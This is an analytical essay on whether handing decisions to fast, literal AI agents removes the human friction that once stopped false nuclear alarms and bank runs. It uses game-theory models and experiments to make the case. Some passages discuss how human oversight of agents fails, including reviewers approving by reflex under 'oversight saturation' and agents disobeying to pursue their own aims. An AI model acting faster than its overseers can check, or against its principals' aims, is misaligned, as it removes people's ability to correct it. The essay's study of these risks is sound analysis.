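# Loss of human friction when decisions are delegated to fast automated agents

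## The argument and its terms

Human friction is the slowness, hesitation and discretion that people bring to decisions. Organisations mostly see it as a drawback, and AI agents (software built on an AI model that acts on someone's behalf) appeal partly because they bring less of it. The friction argument is that slow, reluctant or stubborn people have kept some military crises and market panics from escalating, and that fast agents that follow instructions exactly would not have done so. On this argument, delegating decisions to such agents raises the risk of a shared disaster even if none of them malfunctions and each does exactly what its owner wants.

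At four in the morning on 3 October 1979, the Pentagon's command center telephoned Colonel William Odom, military assistant to the US national security adviser, Zbigniew Brzezinski, to join a conference call about a possible missile attack. Odom (1979) described the call to Brzezinski the same day in *SIOP Changes and Tactical Warning*. One of three radars on the West Coast indicated, with high confidence, that a submarine had launched a missile that would come down 150 nautical miles off Oregon. "Technically", Odom wrote, the duty officer should have moved up to a NUCFLASH conference, which would have added Brzezinski, the Secretary of Defense and General David Jones. The officers at the command center considered doing so, but no second radar had confirmed the track, and the predicted time of impact passed without their convening the conference. A year later, Senators Hart and Goldwater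 (1980), in *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System*, identified the object as a rocket body in low orbit, close to falling back to earth.

The memo supports only the claim that the delay held a false warning at a lower level until it expired. A NUCFLASH conference would have woken more senior people, but it would not have launched anything. Odom remarked that the White House switchboard could have put Brzezinski and the President on the line instantly, with only uncertain data to go on.

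### Principals, agents and three kinds of friction

A principal is the person or institution on whose behalf an agent acts. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) uses the word in the same way. An agent is whoever or whatever acts for the principal. Delegation is handing over a task together with the decisions it involves. The duty officer was an agent, and the United States government was his principal. A faithful agent carries out its principal's instructions without adding doubts or aims of its own, and by that definition the officer was not entirely faithful that morning.

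Odom's account mixes slowness, hesitation and discretion. To distinguish them, one can imagine different officers in the same position, each with a standing instruction to open the NUCFLASH call when a radar indicates a launch with high confidence.

Slowness is the time a person needs to notice, decide and act, whatever the decision. Even an officer with no doubts and no thought of disobeying needs minutes to read the display, find the procedure and reach people by telephone. The delay is the same whether the warning is true or false.

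Hesitation is holding back from a drastic or irreversible step because one doubts the evidence or dreads the result. The missing second radar gave the officer a reason to hesitate. Unlike slowness, hesitation varies with the case: it should grow as the evidence gets thinner and the consequences get worse. (Whether it does so in practice is another matter.)

Discretion means departing from the letter of an instruction by bending, reinterpreting or refusing it. Odom's "technically" refers to this. An officer could show discretion without either of the other habits. For example, an officer who recognised the rocket body at a glance and declined to make the call would have disobeyed quickly and with certainty.

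An AI agent in the same role removes the slowness if it opens the call within a second, the hesitation if it gives no weight to doubts that the instruction leaves out, and the discretion if it treats the instruction as binding in every case. An engineer could remove any one of these and keep the others, for instance by building an agent that reacts instantly but always waits for a second radar. A remedy can also be partial, since a compulsory two-minute pause restores only the slowness.

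People do not always supply friction either. On 3 June 1980 a faulty chip put false missile counts on the displays at Strategic Air Command, which controlled the American bomber force. The duty officer had orders to alert the bombers and tankers upon any indication of attack. He followed them much as a faithful agent would, and crews went to their aircraft and started the engines. Hart and Goldwater report that the command then changed the orders. Under most conditions, the officer would now compare data directly from the warning sensors with data from NORAD, the joint US and Canadian air defence command, before alerting anyone, which built some friction into his instructions.

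That alert also raised a question central to the argument. According to the National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012), journalists asked Pentagon officials whether a future false alarm might set off a "chain reaction", in which Soviet duty officers would see the American alert on their own warning systems and respond in turn. One unnamed official would not assure them that it could not happen. A chain reaction here is a sequence in which each party's action gives the next party a reason to act. A correction is whatever stops the sequence, whether somebody exposes the false signal, the parties reach an agreement, or an authority steps in.

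### Two depositors and a bank

A chain reaction can lead sensible people to a result none of them wants. Suppose two people keep their savings in the same bank, which has lent out most of the money. If both wait until the loans are repaid, each gets 110. If only one withdraws early, the bank has to sell loans at a loss, so the one who withdraws gets 100 and the other gets 40. If both withdraw early, each gets 70.

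| One depositor's payoff | The other waits | The other withdraws |
|---|---|---|
| She waits | 110 | 40 |
| She withdraws | 100 | 70 |

Two of the outcomes, both depositors waiting and both withdrawing, are stable, meaning neither depositor can do better by changing course alone. If both are waiting, a depositor who switches to withdrawing gets 100 instead of 110, and if both are withdrawing, a depositor who switches to waiting gets 40 instead of 70. Game theorists call this an assurance game, in which each party prefers to hold back if the others do and to act if the others act.

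Waiting is the better choice for a depositor only if she thinks the probability *p* that the other will wait is above three quarters. On average, waiting gives her 110*p* + 40(1 − *p*), or 40 + 70*p*, while withdrawing gives her 100*p* + 70(1 − *p*), or 70 + 30*p*. A depositor who puts the odds at two to one that the other will wait should therefore take her money out, even though both would be richer if both stayed. Even if she doesn't believe a rumour about the bank, suspecting that the other depositor might believe it is enough to justify withdrawing.

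If the person who withdraws alone receives 120 instead of 100, the problem becomes a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each person does better by acting, whatever the other does. Withdrawing now beats waiting if the other waits (120 against 110), and it still beats waiting if the other withdraws (70 against 40). The only stable outcome is that both withdraw and get 70.

Both games can end in a coordination failure, meaning an outcome worse for all parties than another they could have reached, even though each chose sensibly. (Hammond and colleagues instead use "miscoordination" for failures among agents that share a goal, and "conflict" for cases where agents with different goals miss an outcome that would have left someone better off and no one worse off.) In the assurance game, an extra day can save the bank if the depositors learn that the rumour was false or that the other is staying.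 In the prisoner's dilemma, a depositor with a day to reflect and perfect information still withdraws. The friction argument therefore fits best where holding back is worthwhile as long as others do the same.

The argument has some force elsewhere too, because effort can deter people from a selfish act that would otherwise benefit them. In an example from Hammond and colleagues, an AI assistant could reserve a table at every restaurant in town within minutes, so that its user can choose later and cancel the rest. Few people would spend an afternoon on the telephone to do that. Once an assistant can do it for them, each diner has a reason to make the extra bookings whatever the other diners do, and restaurants fill up with reservations that nobody means to honour, even though every assistant has served its user well.

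*Agentic Copyright, Data Scraping & AI Governance* (2026) gives another example, from bargaining. A dozen AI agents ask at the same moment to license one creator's work. The creator's agent takes the rush as a sign of high demand and raises the price. The other agents then refuse to sign, even though a deal would have suited everyone.

### Where the argument comes from

The usual starting point is *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)*, in which Critch and Krueger (2020) examine how twenty-nine directions of technical AI research might raise or lower the risk of human extinction. They treat people's relation to AI systems as delegation, and classify it by the number of human principals and then the number of AI systems. A principal is a person, or an institution united enough to be treated as one. In single/single delegation, one principal delegates a task to one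 system. In single/multi delegation, one principal uses several systems. In multi/single delegation, several principals share one system, and in multi/multi delegation, several principals use several systems.

Critch and Krueger expect that powerful single/single arrangements, in which one AI system serves one person, will not stay single/single for long. Outsiders will want a share of the control, the makers may disagree about how to use the system, sellers will have reason to sell copies, and rival laboratories will build their own. Most of the AI safety research they survey deals with single/single delegation, and they point out that success there could do harm. If a breakthrough leads companies to release many AI systems, each serving its own customer, the result is immediately a multi/multi world, and the designers will not have accounted for how their systems affect each other.

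Critch and Krueger set out an optimistic and a pessimistic view of whether people would manage such a world by ordinary political means. The optimist can point to the Montreal Protocol, the treaty against the chemicals that damage the ozone layer, which governments signed in 1987, fourteen years after scientists discovered the damage. The pessimist can point to the First World War and to the "flash crash" of 6 May 2010, when automated trading contributed to a collapse in American share prices within minutes. They also imagine that, ten years from now, half of all humans become able to think a thousand times faster than they can today. Science and diplomacy might leap ahead. But if the industries that gained most were polluting ones, the environment could collapse quickly, and the upheaval might tempt many people to seize power by destructive means. Critch and Krueger suggest that the spread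 of good single/single AI systems could conceivably unsettle society in a similar way. They decline to predict which view will prove right, and conclude only that it would be wise to study multi/multi delegation before the world needs the answers.

Critch and Krueger already make much of the friction argument. They hold that agents can be destabilising together even when each serves its principal, and that a jump in speed is itself a hazard. They also worry that technology outpaces the ability to use it well, which is close to the idea that corrections lag behind actions.

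The rest of the argument is a later reconstruction, including the division into three kinds of friction, the historical claim and the claim that nothing will replace the loss. Critch and Krueger do not claim that human slowness protected anyone when they discuss the flash crash, the First World War and the thought experiment. They cite the war because military tactics had fallen behind weapons such as the machine gun and mustard gas, with appalling casualties. If anything, this example counts against the friction argument, since the generals' slowness to adapt cost lives. The hurried mobilisations of July 1914 would suit the argument much better, but Critch and Krueger do not mention them, and they do not discuss hesitation there either. Something like discretion appears much later in the report, in a story about an employee who refuses a sale that would profit his own company because the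 buyer's representative is betraying her employer by agreeing to the price. Critch and Krueger use the story to illustrate a respect for social norms that AI systems might learn, not a safeguard that delegation takes away.

Two other ideas have contributed to the argument. In Foreign Policy (2018), Paul Scharre of the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, used the term "flash war" for a conflict that spirals out of control at machine speed, as prices do in a flash crash. He observed that regulators have installed circuit breakers that halt trading in a stock when its price moves too quickly, but that battlefields have no equivalent. In October 2025, he told Luisa Rodriguez of 80,000 Hours that competition for speed will eventually push people out of military decisions, though he expects the shift to take decades.

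The other idea is tight coupling, from the sociologist Charles Perrow. In a tightly coupled system, trouble in one part reaches the next before anyone can intervene, and Perrow expected serious accidents in systems that are also complex. Human friction loosens the coupling, as when the few minutes the duty officer took kept a bad radar track from becoming a presidential emergency. Critch and Krueger cite Perrow's theory as a reason for alarm, but they also cite research on highly reliable organisations, some of which have run hazardous systems for decades without incident.

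### Four premises

Put in order, the argument has four premises and a conclusion.

1. Human friction has sometimes stopped chain reactions, by holding up the next step until a correction arrived.
2. AI agents act sooner than people and follow instructions more literally.
3. Corrections do not speed up as much as actions do.
4. Nothing else supplies the protection that is lost.

Conclusion: delegating decisions to AI agents raises the risk of runaway crises and panics, even when every agent does what its principal wants.

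The best evidence for the historical premise is a record, made at the time, of what someone was supposed to do, why he or she held back, and what came to light in the meantime. Odom's memo records all of this unusually well. A case counts for less if later safeguards would have caught the error anyway, or if something other than friction deserves the credit. The June 1980 alarms have both weaknesses. Hart and Goldwater deny that the United States came close to nuclear war, and they credit the people in the system with having "correctly evaluated" false data. Within minutes, all the command posts had concluded that the data were wrong, because no sensor had detected a missile, the numbers followed no logical pattern, and different posts were seeing different things. The credit belongs to quick, sound judgement rather than friction, and a computer program could make the same three checks. Friction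 may also fail when people most need it. The political scientist Scott Sagan, whose doubts the National Security Archive summarises, thinks that if there had been serious tension between Washington and Moscow, officials might have been jumpier and launched bombers, or worse.

*Agentic Copyright, Data Scraping & AI Governance* is the closest recent statement of the premise about AI agents. It describes AI agents that "execute objectives precisely as defined" and whose failures to coordinate often outpace human oversight. An experiment would provide better support if it gave people and AI agents the same instruction and the same doubtful evidence, then recorded how long each took and how often each departed from the literal instruction. AI agents that stop to question an order would count against the premise, and some researchers want to build them. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026) calls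 for "dynamic cognitive friction", the ability to recognise that a request is ambiguous in its context, even if it is technically safe, and to challenge it or ask a human to verify it. If developers can add this ability reliably, literalness is a design choice and the premise describes only agents without the ability. An AI agent that disobeyed to pursue its own aims would also be a counterexample.

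Whether corrections keep pace depends on what they involve. The White House recorded how long some of its false alarms lasted. Odom (1978), in *Daily Report Item*, logged a threat conference that ran from 4:42 to 4:49 p.m., ending when NORAD found a computer mistake in one of its warning systems. A later memo, published by the National Security Archive, describes a Soviet missile launch on 14 March 1980 whose possible track included Alaska, Canada and the tip of Oregon. That conference lasted five minutes, until the officers established that the missiles' impact points were in Kamchatka, on Soviet territory. Quicker officers would probably not have shortened it much, since the sensors had to follow real missiles through the air. Cases like this support the premise, as do corrections that must wait for governments to agree. Corrections that machines can make as fast as the errors they catch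 would count against it. After June 1980 NORAD added programs that traced each outgoing message through every stage of its preparation, and a display of what the other command posts were receiving, which its own staff had previously been unable to see.

The claim that nothing else supplies the protection is the hardest to establish, because one good substitute refutes it wherever that substitute works. One candidate is an imposed delay, which is a pause required by a rule or a system's design, such as a stock exchange's circuit breaker. Another is a standstill, an agreement among the parties not to act for a set time, which AI agents might be able to negotiate for their principals before the damage is done. The claim is stronger where such devices fail under pressure or are absent, as Scharre says they are on the battlefield. AI agents might also bring protections of their own, which would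 weaken the claim. Hammond and colleagues, who are mostly worried about AI agents in conflicts, grant that suitably robust systems could weigh more information than human commanders, estimate their own uncertainty better, and so avoid some needless escalation.

This last possibility matters because the conclusion is about the overall risk. Friction delays agreements and rescues as well as attacks, so losing it would prevent some harm as well as remove some protection. Evidence about final outcomes therefore bears directly on the argument, whether or not the separate premises hold, and some of it counts against the argument. *Choose Your Agent* (2026) cites research in which delegation to agents increased cooperation in collective-risk dilemmas, games where a group must contribute enough between them to avert a shared loss. The Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), another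 Washington think tank, ran randomised crisis simulations in early 2023. Its report *Algorithmic Stability* found that varying the level of AI capability had no observable effect on the players' strategy. However, the players were people with ten or more years of national security experience, and they were uncertain how far a rival had adopted AI. The games tested how experienced humans respond to a rival's automation, not what happens when both sides have handed over the decisions.

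## How delay can stop a chain reaction

Slowness protects people from a false alarm only if a correction arrives before somebody acts. The friction argument's third premise, that corrections do not speed up as much as actions do, is therefore about which comes first when the timing of both is uncertain. A small model illustrates how much depends on this premise, using round numbers chosen for convenience rather than measured.

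### The race between action and correction

One party receives a false alarm and will act on it after a random time that averages *a*. A correction will arrive after a random time that averages *c*. If the correction comes first, the party stands down; otherwise, it acts and the chain reaction begins.

Suppose both times follow an exponential distribution, the usual choice when an event is equally likely to happen at any moment, however long the wait has already lasted. The chance of a correction in the next instant is then proportional to 1/*c*, and the chance of an action is proportional to 1/*a*. The chance that the correction comes first is its share of the total:

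(1/*c*) ÷ (1/*a* + 1/*c*) = *a*/(*a* + *c*)

*Review of the exponential distribution* (Sigman, 2016) derives the same result in more steps. The chance that the party has still not acted at time *t* is exp(−*t*/*a*), where exp means *e* (about 2.718) raised to the power in brackets. The probability density of a correction at time *t* is (1/*c*)exp(−*t*/*c*). Multiplying the two and adding up the products over every possible *t* gives *a*/(*a* + *c*) again.

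If, on average, a correction takes 15 minutes and the party takes an hour to act, a correction is four times as likely as an action at any given moment, so it comes first 80% of the time.

Now let *N* parties see the same alarm. Each has its own independent reaction time averaging *a*, and any one of them can start the chain, so only the quickest matters. The first action comes after *a*/*N* on average, and putting *a*/*N* in place of *a* gives

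*a*/(*a* + *Nc*)

With ten people who each take an hour on average to act, the first action comes after six minutes on average, even though each person is as slow as before. The correction arrives before that first action only 29% of the time.

If an AI agent acts after one second on average, the correction has a 0.1% chance of coming first, even when the agent is the only party. The chance is also 0.1% when such an agent replaces just one of the ten people. When the parties differ in speed, the chance that the correction comes first is its rate divided by the sum of all the rates, a rule that MIT OpenCourseWare's *Competing Exponentials* works through for three competing events. The agent's rate makes up nearly all of that sum, so the other nine people could be far more cautious without noticeably changing the result.

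*The Probability of Accidental Nuclear War* (Marsh, 1985), a thesis at the US Naval Postgraduate School, describes Bereanu's model of the extreme case. In the model, an alarm on one side automatically launches that side's missiles, which trigger the other side's warning system and then its missiles. In such a chain, *a* and the chance of a correction are both practically zero. Marsh objected that the real American system had people making decisions throughout.

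### Corrections that keep up and corrections that lag

If *a* and *c* shrink by the same factor, the factor cancels and the odds do not change. An AI agent that acts in a second is 3,600 times as fast as a person who takes an hour. If corrections also became 3,600 times as fast, they would take a quarter of a second on average and would still come first 80% of the time. In this model, speed does harm only when actions speed up more than corrections.

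*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) makes the same point about history in general. If every process sped up equally, the same events would happen sooner. But if technology speeds up and people do not, the effect is like slowing people down. The paper compares fitting a century of technological change into a decade to living through the last hundred years awake for only an hour and forty minutes a day.

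Computers can speed up some corrections as much as they speed up actions. They can compare one sensor's data with another's, check a message for errors and send everyone the result. Checks of this kind exposed the false missile counts of June 1980. If an alarm needs only this sort of correction, faster agents need not make it more dangerous.

In Marsh's timeline of a missile warning, a satellite detects the launch first, and a different type of sensor confirms it three to seven minutes later, depending on the missile's trajectory. Meanwhile, officers hold a series of conferences of a minute or two each, which Marsh thought they might cut to 30 seconds each if a submarine had fired the missile from nearby. AI agents could shorten the conferences further, but not the wait for the second detection. Sometimes the only confirmation is that nothing happens. Marsh calls the extra time "a blessing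 in disguise" because if the system predicts an impact in 10 minutes and the officers are still deliberating after 15, there was probably no launch.

Legal procedures often have fixed timetables. The US Food and Drug Administration must announce meetings of its advisory committees at least 15 days ahead. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* suggests this may be why a key meeting on the Pfizer-BioNTech covid vaccine took place almost a month after the trial results. A legislature could shorten the notice period, but it would have to do so before the emergency.

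Deliberation by officials may be the hardest delay to shorten. The same paper describes a hypothetical Cuban missile crisis that runs ten times as fast, so that its thirteen days become 31 hours. It quotes Robert Kennedy, who took part in the negotiations and believed that a decision within twenty-four hours would have been "quite different and filled with far more risks". AI advisers might help officials reach a good decision sooner, but as long as people make the final decision, they still have to read the advice, argue about it and make up their minds.

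Corrections can take longer when agents act faster. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes "oversight saturation", in which AI agents produce more work than their human reviewers can check. Reviewers start to trust the output too readily and approve requests by reflex, and the problem grows with the number of agents. *Deliberate Pacing for Human Oversight in Agentic Software Development* (2026) points out that late corrections in software development may also take more work, because the agents have built further decisions on an unchecked assumption. It adds that people can sometimes oversee agents without slowing them down, by monitoring them as they work or reviewing the results afterwards. Such oversight is enough if someone can still undo the mistake.

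### A minimum delay that binds everyone

Suppose a rule forbids every party to act until a fixed time *d* has passed. The chance that a correction arrives during the pause is

1 − exp(−*d*/*c*)

With *c* at 15 minutes, a 15-minute pause gives a correction a 63% chance of arriving in time, a 24-minute pause gives it 80%, and an hour gives it 98%. The formula does not include the number of parties or their speed.

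| Who can start the chain | Chance that the correction comes first |
|---|---|
| One person averaging 60 minutes | 80% |
| Ten people averaging 60 minutes each | 29% |
| Nine such people and one AI agent averaging 1 second | 0.1% |
| One AI agent averaging 1 second | 0.1% |
| Any number of people or AI agents, after a shared 24-minute pause | about 80% or more |

Without a rule, ten people acting independently would each have to take ten hours on average to give the correction an 80% chance of arriving before any of them acts. A shared pause of 24 minutes gives the same chance because the risk depends on how soon the first person acts, and the pause prevents any early action. Even if people are slow on average, one of the ten may still act in the first few minutes, and this becomes more likely as the group grows. The formula gives the worst case, in which somebody acts the moment the pause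 ends. If the parties are people who then take their usual time, the correction has more time to arrive.

The protection depends on the rule binding everyone who can start the chain. A single exempt AI agent brings the chance back down to about 0.1%.

The same formula appears in research on nuclear risk. In *Analyzing and Reducing the Risks of Inadvertent Nuclear War*, Barrett, Baum and Hostetler (2013) assume that officers take an exponentially distributed time to resolve a false alarm from a single type of sensor. They also assume that neither the United States nor Russia would launch over such an alarm until its decision time ran out. Decision time is how long a country has before an incoming attack could prevent a coordinated response. The accompanying *Appendix and Supplement* (2013) gives 3.5 minutes as the most likely value for the average time to resolve an alarm. For the United States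 in a crisis, the most likely decision time is 20.25 minutes if the alarm suggests land-based missiles, but only 3.25 minutes if it suggests submarine-launched missiles. With these values, the formula gives a 99.7% chance of resolving a land-based missile alarm in time and about a 60% chance for a submarine-launched missile alarm.

Barrett and colleagues then modelled what would happen if both countries kept their missile submarines far from each other's coasts, which would allow more time for decisions. The median estimate of the yearly probability of inadvertent nuclear war fell from 0.9% to 0.3%. If only one country did so, it fell to 0.5%. The 0.9% estimate is very uncertain, with a 90% range from 0.02% to 7%, and Barrett and colleagues advise readers to trust the trends more than the exact values. The direction of the effect follows almost directly from the model's assumptions, so the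 model illustrates the value of a minimum delay but is not independent evidence for it.

### Where the model fails

Delay helps only if the alarm is false or help is coming. If a missile warning is accurate, no correction will arrive and the pause only uses up time. A pause also cannot save an insolvent bank that has no rescuer.

Delay also slows people who are trying to prevent harm, as the vaccine meeting may have done. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) lists computer security measures that cannot wait for a person, such as cutting off a machine that is leaking data. It proposes that an accountable person decide in advance which steps an automated system may take without approval, choosing only those that the organisation can reverse soon enough. The system would need approval for any other step, and could not take it at all if there were no time to wait. This would largely confine delay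 to irreversible steps, where correcting a mistake afterwards would be too late. It doesn't help when a step is both urgent and irreversible, such as firing missiles before they are destroyed.

The model also assumes that reaction times are exponential, which makes an immediate reaction more likely than a reaction at any later moment. This is unrealistic because people need some time just to understand an alarm. If each of the ten people needs at least five minutes, and the average is still an hour, the chance that the correction arrives before any of them reacts rises from 29% to 48%. In this respect the model understates the protection that human slowness gives.

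Other changes lower the chance that a correction arrives in time. If it always takes exactly 15 minutes, as a physical check might, the chance that none of the ten acts before it arrives is only 8%. Some alarms also recur. According to NORAD figures given by Marsh, the number of conferences it called each year to evaluate possible threats rose from 43 in 1977 to 255 in 1983. Even if each correction has an 80% chance of arriving in time, the chance that ten in a row do is only 11%.

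Wallace, Crissey and Sennott (1986), in *Accidental Nuclear War*, used NORAD data to estimate the danger if both sides were ready to launch on a warning alone. They concluded that a lengthy crisis would have about a 50% chance of producing a false alarm severe enough to trigger an attack. Marsh had criticised earlier work by Sennott and Crissey for counting every conference about a possible threat as a false alarm. She attributed the rise in conferences to more sensitive sensors, more Soviet missile tests and a change in the criteria for calling a conference.

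The crowd formula also assumes that a single action is enough to start the chain, but a bank might survive four withdrawals and fail at the fifth. With the original numbers and independent depositors, a correction arrives before the fifth of ten people acts 87% of the time, compared with 29% for the first. With ten AI agents that average one second, it arrives before the fifth acts less than 0.1% of the time. When a disaster needs several people to act, ordinary slowness therefore protects a crowd much better, and delegation can remove more protection.

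### Speed and sameness

The independence assumption obscures a second difference between people and AI agents. People react at different times and in different ways. One depositor withdraws at the first rumour, another telephones the bank, and a third never hears about it. Copies of one AI model may all read the rumour in the same way and act together. That problem would come from the agents' similarity rather than their speed, and it could occur even if each agent took an hour to decide. Hammond and colleagues list correlated failures among similar agents separately from feedback loops.

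If ten copies always act at the same moment, they share one reaction time instead of having ten, and the chance that a correction comes first goes back up from 29% to 80%. But when the copies do act first, all ten have acted, and the correction has nothing left to interrupt. A shared pause doesn't solve this, because if no correction has come by the time it ends, all the copies are released at once.

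Mori and Johnson (2026), in *Three AI-agents walk into a bar*, give a formula for the effect of sameness on a shared resource. Suppose each of *N* agents asks for a unit of it with probability *p*, and the correlation between any two agents' requests is *ρ*. The variance of total demand, a measure of how widely it swings, is then

*Np*(1 − *p*)[1 + (*N* − 1)*ρ*]

If 100 agents each ask half the time, average demand is 50. If they are independent, the standard deviation is 5, so demand above 60 is rare. A correlation of only 0.1 between agents raises the standard deviation to 16.5 and makes demand above 60 common. The formula for the standard deviation does not include time.

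Mori and Johnson also ran an experiment with language models, based on a puzzle about a bar that is worth visiting only when it isn't too crowded. They made 43 runs of 30 to 100 rounds, with 154 agents in groups of three or four. In each round, every agent chose whether to request one unit of a resource that could meet one or two requests. An agent scored a point by requesting when there was enough capacity or by holding back when there was not, and otherwise lost a point. The agents knew the size of the group, the capacity and the recent demand, but they could not communicate. Most types of agent also received a short personality description, such as "cautious" or "optimistic".

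In groups of four with room for two, the larger models (GPT-4, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5) overloaded the resource in 72.5% of rounds, and the smaller ones (GPT-3.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude 3 Haiku) in 53.8%. Four agents tossing coins would overload it in 31.25%. Mori and Johnson warn that personalities and other settings also varied between runs, so the comparison between large and small models does not isolate the effect of size. Their figures are also hard to reconcile. An overload needs at least three of the four agents, so a rate of 72.5% would mean that agents took part in an overload in more than half of rounds on average. But Mori and Johnson place 19 of the 20 large-model agents from groups of four in a cluster whose members took part in one in only about a fifth of rounds on average.

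Speed did not matter in the experiment because each agent made one decision per round, no agent gained by answering first, and no correction was coming. The results therefore don't show whether a correction can arrive before agents act.

These results are also weaker evidence about the effect of similarity between agents than they appear. Mori and Johnson suggest that similar reasoning led the agents to make their requests together. Yet in groups of three with the same personality, their measure of diversity stayed between 2.88 and 2.98, where 3 means no correlation. Groups of optimists overloaded a resource with room for one in 89% of rounds, mostly because each agent asked so often. Three agents that each asked independently nine times in ten would overload it in 97% of rounds. The optimists shared a habit of asking too often, which a different instruction changed. Groups of cautious agents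 caused overloads in only 25% of rounds.

Variety among agents does not reliably prevent overload either. Johnson (2026), in *Increasing intelligence in AI agents can worsen collective outcomes*, put seven agents built on six small, old language models through 500 rounds of a similar game, repeated 20 times for each capacity. When the resource had room for fewer than half of the agents, varied agents that learned from experience overloaded it more often than baseline agents that chose at random, with odds matched to the capacity. Johnson describes the baseline agents as identical, but they shared only a design, and each chose independently of the others. By his calculation, identical agents that learned did worse than the varied learners, because all seven could make the same choice at once. When there was room for most of the agents, the varied learners did best.

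Outside the laboratory, speed and sameness often occur together. *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents* (2026) cites cases in which automated programs gathering training data for language models accidentally took small code-hosting websites offline. Many programs wanted the same pages, and each could request them far faster than a human reader. Limiting each program's request rate would address the speed. To address the sameness, Mori and Johnson recommend making the final decision partly random, so that agents with the same information don't all make the same request.

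## When fast or delegated responses raise cooperation

In the race model, the parties react only to an alarm, not to one another, so faster action never helps. In many real disputes, each side also considers how the other will respond. If a partner can notice a betrayal and respond at once, the betrayer gains little, so fast agents could make cooperation safer. Delegation may also help apart from speed. In several experiments, people who instructed a machine in advance behaved more generously than people who made each decision as it arose. These two findings are the strongest evidence against the friction argument.

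### Why a quick reply deters betrayal

Suppose two partners earn points every second for a minute, with payoffs that make each moment a prisoner's dilemma. Either can switch between cooperating and defecting (choosing selfishly) at any time. While both cooperate, each earns 10 points a second. If only one defects, the defector earns 18 and the other earns nothing. If both defect, each earns 4.

Suppose also that each partner starts by cooperating and answers a defection by defecting for the rest of the minute. A defector earns 8 extra points a second until the partner reacts. After that, both earn 4 points a second, 6 less than if they had kept cooperating.

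If the partner takes 10 seconds to react, someone who defects with 20 seconds left gains 80 points in the first 10 seconds and loses 60 in the last 10, for a net gain of 20. If the partner takes 0.1 seconds, the defector gains 0.8 points and then loses 119.4.

| | Partner reacts in 10 seconds | Partner reacts in 0.1 seconds |
|---|---|---|
| Gain before the partner reacts | 80 points | 0.8 points |
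| Net result of defecting with 20 seconds left | +20 points | −118.6 points |
| When defecting beats cooperating to the end | Last 23.3 seconds | Last 0.23 seconds |

A potential victim who can react quickly deters exploitation. An agent that reacts in 0.1 seconds can easily exploit a person who needs 10 seconds, but that person can remove the incentive to do so by getting an equally fast agent.

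The end of the game makes cooperation hard to sustain. Each partner knows the other will be tempted to defect in the final seconds, and so has a reason to defect slightly earlier. That gives the other a reason to defect earlier still. If both follow this reasoning all the way back, they defect from the start.

Friedman and Oprea (2012) argue in *A Continuous Dilemma* that when players react quickly, they gain little by preempting a partner's defection. A player who never defects first but always answers a defection would earn the most by guessing exactly when her partner will defect and defecting one reaction time sooner. By not doing so, she gives up 8 points a second for one reaction time, then another 4 points a second while her partner exploits her. With 10-second reactions, she gives up as much as 120 of the 600 points that full cooperation would earn, compared with at most 1.2 points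 with 0.1-second reactions.

This explanation holds only if players will forgo a very small gain, as people often do. An AI agent that pursues every fraction of a point for its principal, and expects its counterpart to do the same, might still reason backward from the end of the game and defect at the start, however fast it is.

### Experiments in continuous time

Friedman and Oprea tested the idea on students at the University of California, Santa Cruz. In sessions of about ten people, the students played 32 one-minute games, each with a randomly chosen, anonymous partner. In the continuous version, they could switch choices at any time and saw their partner's choice almost immediately. In a second version, the minute was divided into eight turns, and players saw their partner's choice only at the end of each turn. In a third, they saw it only at the end of the minute. All three versions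 had the same length and possible earnings, so only the opportunity to respond differed.

The experiment used four sets of payoffs. Mutual cooperation was always worth 10 to each player, and cooperating with a defector was worth nothing. The table gives the median share of time that pairs spent in mutual cooperation after 12 games.

| Payoff for defecting alone, and for mutual defection | Continuous | Eight turns | One decision |
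|---|---|---|---|
| 14 and 4 | 93% | 75% | 0% |
| 18 and 4 | 89% | 50% | 0% |
| 14 and 8 | 91% | 0% | 0% |
| 18 and 8 | 81% | 0% | 0% |
| All four | 89% | 25% | 0% |

The computer chose the opening moves at random. Of the pairs that began with at least one player defecting, 95% eventually reached mutual cooperation, half of them within three seconds. The median player took 0.62 seconds to answer a defection. When a player broke off cooperation before the last ten seconds, the defector usually switched back first, and the pair resumed cooperating 85% of the time.

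In further sessions, Friedman and Oprea varied the number of turns from two to sixty. With two or four turns, cooperation never got going. It then rose steadily, and with sixty one-second turns it came close to the continuous level. Their model predicts this pattern. For a payoff *x* for defecting alone and *y* for mutual defection, the predicted median rate of cooperation is

1 − √2 × *xτ*/(10 − *y*)

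where *τ* is the reaction time as a fraction of the whole game. With the payoffs in the worked example, the formula gives 99% for reactions of 0.1 seconds. For 10 seconds it gives 29%, and that is the edge of its range: with anything slower, the model predicts little or no cooperation.

Because *τ* is a fraction, "fast" means fast compared with the length of the relationship. Students with ordinary human reflexes were quick enough for a one-minute game. If AI agents both react and finish their dealings a hundred times faster, *τ* stays the same and cooperation does not increase.

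*Time horizon and cooperation in continuous time* (Bigoni, Casari and colleagues, 2015) compared games that had a fixed ending with games that could stop at a random moment. The study tested each kind of ending in short games of about 20 seconds and long games of about a minute, with 48 people in each of the four conditions (*Supplement to "Time Horizon and Cooperation in Continuous Time"*, 2015). People found it easier to establish and keep up cooperation when the ending was fixed, in stark contrast to earlier results from games played in turns. They did defect near a fixed ending, but later and later as they gained experience. Few real disputes end at an announced time, and crises and panics are closer to the random condition, where cooperation was harder.

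Cooperation between the players can also harm everyone else. Friedman and Oprea mention a computer system from the early 1990s that let American airlines change their fares quickly and watch each other's. According to the US Department of Justice, it helped the airlines keep prices high, costing consumers up to two billion dollars.

### Joining in without fear of being alone

Short gaps between moves can also help in an assurance game. Gale (1995), in *Dynamic Coordination Games*, analysed how long a group may delay when each member gains from others taking part. For a group of a given size, every equilibrium outcome approaches the efficient one as the gap between opportunities to move shrinks towards zero. If the gap stays fixed, in some equilibria the delay grows in proportion to the size of the group.

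Slow responses can cause coordination failures. Suppose ten banks could together rescue an eleventh, but none wants to be the only one to put money in, so each waits to see the previous bank commit. If each can act once a day, the rescue takes ten days, and the first bank is exposed for most of that time, which is a good reason not to go first. If each can act once a second, the rescue takes ten seconds and going first carries little risk.

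However, the result covers only half of the problem, because the ten banks start out uncoordinated and have to reach the good outcome. Depositors at a healthy bank are already in it, and the danger is that somebody withdraws.

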